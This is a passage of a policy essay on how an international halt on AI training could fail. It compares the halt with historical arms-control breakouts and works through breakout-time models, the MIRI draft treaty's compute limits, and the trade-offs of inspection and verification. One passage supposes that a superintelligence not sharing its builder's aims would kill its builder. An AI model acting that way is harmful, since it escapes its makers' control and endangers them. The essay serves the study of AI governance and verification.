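The major powers probably had less to gain from testing than Khrushchev did. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and Russia 715, according to Arms Control Association figures quoted by Lendon. Both can maintain their weapons using this experience, computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. China has carried out only 45 tests and might learn more from new ones, but testing would also give the United States and Russia a reason to resume. A large test would be hard to hide, and rivals could respond with their own.

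### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the state was not to do | What tempted it | Preparation | What rivals knew | Gain | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1930s | Exceed fixed limits on warships | A fleet able to defeat the Americans in the western Pacific | Battleship designs from 1934 | Two years' notice, but not the size of the ships | A better ratio for a few years | Much larger American shipbuilding |
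| Soviet nuclear tests, 1961 | Test before the West did | Better warheads and pressure over Berlin | Many months at the test sites | Two days' public notice | Test data and some better warheads | Underground tests within weeks, atmospheric tests within eight months |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s to 1992 | Develop or hold them at all | New biological techniques and suspicion of the Americans | Continuous secret work | Suspicion from 1979, details from 1989 | Weapons of no visible strategic use | Accusations and diplomatic pressure |
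| American missile defence, 2002 | Defend the whole country | Protection against small attacks | Years of open research | Six months' notice | A limited defence | New Russian weapons and the end of START II |
| Major powers' nuclear tests since the 1990s | Explode nuclear weapons | Better warheads and alleged secret tests by rivals | Orders to prepare in 2025 | Public threats | None known | Threats to test in return |

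No breakout in the table produced a lasting advantage over a major rival. This is some evidence that a state tempted to break an AI halt for such an advantage wouldn't get it. But rivals could respond each time because they still had the factories, scientists and independence to do so. A decisive strategic advantage would by definition take that ability away, and none of these governments was close to having one. These cases therefore don't show whether the first state to reach superintelligence would also fail to gain a lasting advantage.

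This record also gives critics of AI halts some support. These governments gave up restraint for gains much smaller than domination, and a larger gain would presumably have tempted them more. Yet the size of the opportunity explains only part of what they did. Khrushchev had a crisis to manage, Japanese officers resented an unequal treaty, Soviet officials suspected cheating, and Americans feared countries outside the agreement.

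### What carries over to AI

A halt on AI training could fail during a dispute unrelated to AI. If the United States and China were close to war over Taiwan, for example, a government might resume training to show resolve or help its armed forces, even if it had been content with the halt a month earlier. Inspections would not remove that motive, but they could make it less useful to prepare in secret while talks continued, as the Soviet Union did in 1961.

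Preparation would be hard to forbid completely. Just as the Soviet scientists already had a tested design and an old casing, AI developers would have saved models, training data and written plans. Developers could also use their chips to run permitted systems during a halt and return them to training afterwards, so they might lose less readiness than the American test programme did. A notice period like those in the naval and missile treaties would help rivals only if it was longer than the breakout time.

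Substitutes could make a halt easier to bear. Weapons laboratories can maintain old warheads without exploding them, so they lose less under the nuclear testing moratorium. Governments under an AI halt could keep using existing models and study how to make stronger ones safe. However, the United States and Russia already had arsenals they considered adequate when they stopped testing. A government that thought its best AI was still far from what it needed would find such substitutes less satisfying.

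Scher uses arms control to show that states have made similar agreements before, but he warns against assuming that AI would be as easy to restrain. Private companies build AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. The expected profits are also far larger than those at stake in some earlier bans. Scher compares the market for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which was worth about $10 billion around the time of the ban, with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion in 2025. The difference in scale is real, although the ratio means little because a company's share value doesn't measure the size of a market.

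Another difference that Scher identifies favours restraint. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over opponents, but a superintelligence that did not share its builder's aims would kill the builder too. Khrushchev could expect to control his bomb, but a leader who feared losing control of a forbidden AI would have a reason to hold back that none of the governments in these cases had.

They did, however, accept lesser dangers to their own people. Sakharov had calculated that each megaton of even a "clean" explosion would cause about 6,600 early deaths worldwide over 8,000 years, or about 330,000 for the Tsar Bomba. Biopreparat carried on for more than a decade after the deaths in Sverdlovsk. When the nuclear powers finally dealt with fallout in 1963, they moved their tests underground, where they could keep improving their weapons. None of these harms threatened the survival of the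 state, as Scher's superintelligence would. But a government that saw loss of control as a smaller or more distant danger might treat it as the nuclear powers treated fallout, taking precautions at home while continuing to build.

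## Setting the threshold below the expected advantage

In most of the historical cases, rivals had time to respond to a breakout. The parties to an AI halt could try to give themselves similar time by stopping development early, while the best permitted model is still far from providing a decisive advantage. A state that broke the agreement would then need a long time to gain much, and the others could stop it before it did.

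An early threshold lowers a defector's chance of obtaining superintelligence, though it doesn't reduce the value of having it. The threshold could therefore work even if the critics are right about how much superintelligence would be worth to a state.

### The breakout-time test

The parties have enough time to stop a defector only if

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to respond.

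Detection is complete once rivals have convincing evidence of forbidden work. They then need time to decide how to respond, and the response takes time to have an effect. In the example below, they respond by stopping the project through sanctions, sabotage or force.

The example uses the growth rates given earlier for automated research. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year when AI doubles the speed of progress. Inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a hidden project in any month, and governments need one month to decide and four months to stop it. The table gives the results for different gaps in effective compute between the best permitted model and one that would give a decisive advantage. The last two columns assume the doubled speed.

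| Gap in effective compute | Breakout time | Chance that rivals stop the project | Breakout time at double speed | Chance that rivals stop it at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6 months | 20% | 3 months | 0% |
| 10-fold | 13 months | 82% | 6 months | 25% |
| 100-fold | 25 months | 99% | 13 months | 82% |
| 1,000-fold | 38 months | 99.9% | 19 months | 95% |

With the payoffs used earlier, a state that expected little harm from a failed bid complied only if its rivals were at least 96 per cent likely to stop it. A hundredfold gap meets that standard at normal speed, but a tenfold gap doesn't. At double speed, even a thousandfold gap falls just short.

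The tenfold gap shows why drafters shouldn't rely on averages. Rivals would need about nine and a half months on average to find and stop the project, three months less than the breakout time. But detection would sometimes take much longer, and the defector would succeed almost one time in five.

A harsher penalty makes a smaller gap acceptable. In the earlier example, a 47 per cent chance of stopping the defector was enough if rivals would also attack its economy or armed forces. A tenfold gap would then be enough at normal speed. All of these figures assume that the parties know how far the permitted model is from a decisive advantage, which nobody can measure.

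### A breakout-time rule modelled on the Iran deal

A proposal posted online in September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington, would write breakout time into the agreement, much as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. The parties would set the threshold low enough that a skilled and well-funded team starting there would still need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The author defines these as fully autonomous self-improvement, the ability to carry out biological attacks on people, or both.

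The proposal starts from the observation that AI models help to build their successors, so going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous model will take less time than going from 60 to 80 per cent. A model at 80 per cent might be harmless in itself but still leave rivals too little time to catch a cheat.

The two to three years include a large margin for error. The author wants at least one real year, because human institutions react slowly, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. In the table, a threefold error like this would cut the breakout time for a hundredfold gap from 25 months to about eight, and the chance of stopping the defector from 99 to 53 per cent.

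The parties could also lengthen the breakout time by limiting chips. The author suggests that permitting GPT-6 with a given number of chips might give roughly the same breakout time as permitting an earlier model, Fable 5.0, with twice as many. The threshold could move down as well as up. If someone leaked a method that made AI algorithms 20 per cent more efficient, the parties might have to delete their best permitted model and return to its predecessor.

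By the author's estimates, the rule would already require deletions. The author thought fully autonomous self-improvement was only one or two years away at the pace of September 2026, and wanted developers to destroy the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Nobody can recall openly released models, so the parties could not go back further than the best of these, which the author put six to eight months behind the leading closed models.

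The comparison with Iran is weakest on measurement. Inspectors there could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, and experts could calculate from those figures how long a bomb would take. An AI breakout time is a forecast about research, and rival governments would have reason to dispute it. The Iran deal also collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2018. The author blames politics rather than the breakout rule, but a long breakout time did not keep the United States in the agreement.

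The rule is more cautious than necessary against a defector seeking military dominance, because armed forces would need additional time to turn self-improving AI into weapons.

### The MIRI draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would limit something inspectors can count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limits on training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs):

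- **Above 10^22 FLOP**, a developer must report a training run in advance and show inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- **Above 10^23 FLOP**, nobody may carry out post-training, which means further training of an existing model.
- **Above 10^24 FLOP**, nobody may train a model at all, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

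Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. The draft treaty is an immediate moratorium because its limits would apply as soon as it took effect. A capability-triggered halt could adopt similar limits once its trigger fired, but developers would by then have better algorithms and more chips.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, so the ban starts at a twentieth of that amount. The permitted models would be more capable than that fraction suggests, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If algorithms improve threefold a year, training an equally capable model takes a twentieth of the compute after about 2.7 years, roughly the time between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the draft's publication in November 2025. By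 then, a developer training at the limit could have produced something like the original GPT-4. The limit would still have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The draft also gives each country 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A cluster just below the limit would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, and about two years to perform 10^24 even at full theoretical speed, so someone who hid a few such clusters would make slow progress.

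A government that openly seized its own registered chips could move much faster. Suppose it took over a data centre with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and ran them at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. It could repeat GPT-4's training run in about six days and complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about ten months. Inspectors would notice the seizure almost immediately, but rivals would still have to decide how to respond, and act, before the run finished.

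Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that existing chips make the breakout time too short. If the parties decommissioned their AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips so people can continue using existing models, and relies on strong verification and the will to enforce it. Gathering the chips in a few declared sites also makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable.

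Under the draft treaty described in MIRI's *Summary*, a state has only five days to answer an inquiry and must give 12 months' notice before it withdraws. During those months, the other parties may take steps to ensure that it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence. But the treaty's Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the protective actions the treaty permits, which range from sanctions to, as a last resort, targeted military strikes.

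### How better algorithms and more chips erode a limit

A fixed compute limit becomes weaker as researchers learn to get more from each calculation. Scher and colleagues use an improvement rate of about threefold a year, based on past trends, so each year a developer needs about a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same capability. The table compares this with assumed rates of sixfold and sixtyfold to show what faster progress would do.

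| Improvement in algorithms | Time for a tenfold gain | What a 10^24 FLOP run could match after two years, by today's standards |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 2.1 years | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold a year | 1.3 years | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 60-fold a year | 0.6 years | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

The parties could lower the limit to keep pace, and the draft lets its technical body propose this. But they would also have to lower the cluster size that counts. At threefold a year, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, less than one after three, and about a fifth of one after four, which is within the range of a home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor so many machines, and they think it would be wrong to try.

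They therefore want to restrict research as well, both because methods improve steadily and because progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. A similar jump might give inspectors little warning. Researchers might also find a way to build powerful AI with far fewer chips, which would go undetected under a treaty based on counting chips.

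MIRI explains that the restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading training across many sites. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

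These rules would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips. A government could keep a small team working secretly on algorithms while its registered chips sat idle. If the team achieved a tenfold gain, a state that had seemed 25 months from a decisive advantage would be about 13 months away. The treaty's technical body couldn't adjust the limit, because it wouldn't know anything had changed.

New chips shorten the breakout time too. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a leading country that pauses while computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. A rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it did so two years later. Gan calculates that the pause can last about 19 months before the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the countries gain by cooperating.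 Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the pause unstable from the start.

Gan chose these values for illustration, so they don't predict how long a real halt would last. The more useful result is that a halt without limits on chip production becomes less stable every month, even if nobody cheats and no algorithm improves. The parties could slow this by limiting how many chips they add. In the same scenario, a rival six months behind but with as many chips as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months from the start, so helping the laggard draw level would leave the leader less time to react.

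### Inspection and secrecy

Close inspection catches cheating sooner, but it can also expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this trade-off has prevented many arms control agreements. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without learning so much that their government could gain by attacking or outarming the state they inspect. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use inspections to help overthrow him, so he obstructed them, and other governments could not confirm that he had ended his weapons programmes.

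An early threshold could let inspectors make do with less access. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the faster a state could cheat successfully and the more it would gain, the more closely others have to watch it. If a defector would need years to reach a decisive advantage, inspectors could miss the cheating for several months and still find it in time.

The model also qualifies the objection to capability-triggered halts. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed no secrets, two states could make a deal however large the prize for cheating. With perfect inspections, a state would learn of a breach immediately and respond as it would have without a deal. The defector would gain nothing over an ordinary arms race, and both sides would lose the savings from restraint. This is less reassuring for a leading AI power that let its rival catch up during the halt, because the leader would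 resume the race in a worse position than it held before the halt.

Whether AI inspections would reveal too much depends on what inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman point out that making nuclear material requires a few large, conspicuous plants, whereas a state could quickly turn that material into bombs at any of many military bases. Large AI data centres resemble the plants, while secret work on algorithms is more like building the bombs.

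In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are much more pessimistic about AI. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so similar and so closely connected that inspectors could not tell them apart without learning economic and military secrets. They therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant and learn little about a country's conventional forces, but inspectors of a leading AI model would probably need its algorithms, training data and details of how its owner used it.

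Their argument applies most strongly to an agreement that permits frontier models and restricts what states do with them. Inspectors enforcing a ban on large training runs would mainly need to know where the chips were and whether they were training anything, and inspecting a chip that is switched off would reveal few secrets. But the MIRI draft requires much more disclosure for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, including all of their code and data. Inspectors would also have to confirm that chips running existing models weren't secretly training new ones, and some of those models would be doing military work.

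Governments could reduce the risk by keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests finding undeclared sites through suppliers' records of specialised equipment and through news and social media reports of construction. It also warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters. If they could train effectively on thousands of consumer devices, monitoring AI chips would fail.

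Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel rather than a treaty. Its members, leading states and companies, would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance with separate hardware or technical markers. This might make later arms control easier, but it wouldn't delay the next general-purpose model, so it wouldn't lengthen the breakout time.

### How the form of verification changes the gain from defecting first

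The verification method also affects how large a lead the first defector can expect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a proposed tamper-resistant processor that would accompany each AI chip. Under a verification agreement, this processor would show other states what the chip had been doing, but the owner could still break the rules. Under a ruleset agreement, the chip would not run forbidden work, and no state could change the rules alone.

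Aarne and Petrie expect verification to be more stable than a ruleset in most circumstances. When inspectors detect a breach of a verification agreement, the other side can restart its own training immediately, so the defector's chance of winning the race stays close to 50 per cent. If a state secretly finds a way around a ruleset, its rivals' chips will keep blocking forbidden work until the rivals find a way around it too, so the defector could build a longer lead.

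In the model, continued cooperation is worth 1, and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0. If victory is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state should defect only if it has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. A verification agreement that kept the state's chance of winning near 50 per cent would therefore hold.

That result holds only if the prize is modest. In the earlier example, victory was worth 50 and compliance 3, a ratio of almost 17 to 1. At that ratio and the same risk of catastrophe, a 7 per cent chance of winning would be enough to make a state defect, and a restarted race would offer it much better odds. So if states expect a decisive advantage, rivals have to be able to stop a defector's project, because threatening to restart their own wouldn't be enough to deter it.

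Aarne and Petrie recognise that if a state could win, or cause a catastrophe, before others could respond, a ruleset would be more stable because it would prevent a government from switching its registered data centres to forbidden training. In 2025 they thought such a breakout implausible because it would have to succeed within hours to outrun nearly real-time verification. But governments could realistically expect only detection to happen within hours. If they need months to agree on a response and carry it out, a breakout that took several weeks could succeed too.

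### What an early threshold costs

An early halt sacrifices more than a late one because it lasts longer and prevents a greater number of useful models. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean forgoing beneficial capabilities, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. People could keep using existing models, but a government might reasonably expect much more from the next ones.

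These losses also make compliance less attractive. In the earlier example, if an early halt cut the value of compliance from 3 to 2, rivals would have to be at least 98 per cent likely to stop a defector, up from 96 per cent. A hundredfold gap still meets that standard at normal speed. If the halt made compliance worth no more than a failed bid, no gap would be large enough to deter defection.

An early threshold would also require governments to stop before they could see the danger. Scher and colleagues argue for caution because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, but they admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Barten made his treaty conditional to avoid asking this of governments, so an early threshold gives up much of what made his proposal easier to sign. But in the three-stage example,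 a mutual pause was stable while the winner's advantage was still small. An agreement signed then would already be in place when the advantage grew, though it would still have to hold through that stage.

For some capabilities an early threshold is no longer possible. OpenAI's Astra already meets the company's Critical level for cyber attack, and a ban on further training wouldn't take that ability away. Scher and colleagues point out that if a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more intrusive measures. The owner of a model that could automate much of AI research could also use it to find better algorithms and so get around limits on hardware.

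Deleting such models would restore some of the distance, as the September proposal intends, but inspectors would find it hard to confirm the deletion. A model's weights are a computer file, so a state could hide a copy. If one side kept its best model and the other deleted its own, the side that cheated would start a breakout well ahead.

Letting developers keep running models they have already trained above the limit creates a different problem. The MIRI draft would allow this but ban training new models of the same size. If American companies had the best models when the treaty took effect, China could not lawfully train models to match them and might see the halt as a way to preserve the American lead. To avoid this, the parties could share access to those models or let China catch up before the ban began, although catching up would use some of the time that an early threshold is meant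 to save.

The parties could set the threshold closer to the expected advantage if they prepared for verification before agreeing to stop anything. MIRI describes a sequence in which the United States and China first track chips at home, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. If inspectors already had a reliable chip register when the halt began, they could detect cheating sooner. Each month of earlier detection would let the parties set the threshold about a month closer with the same margin of safety.
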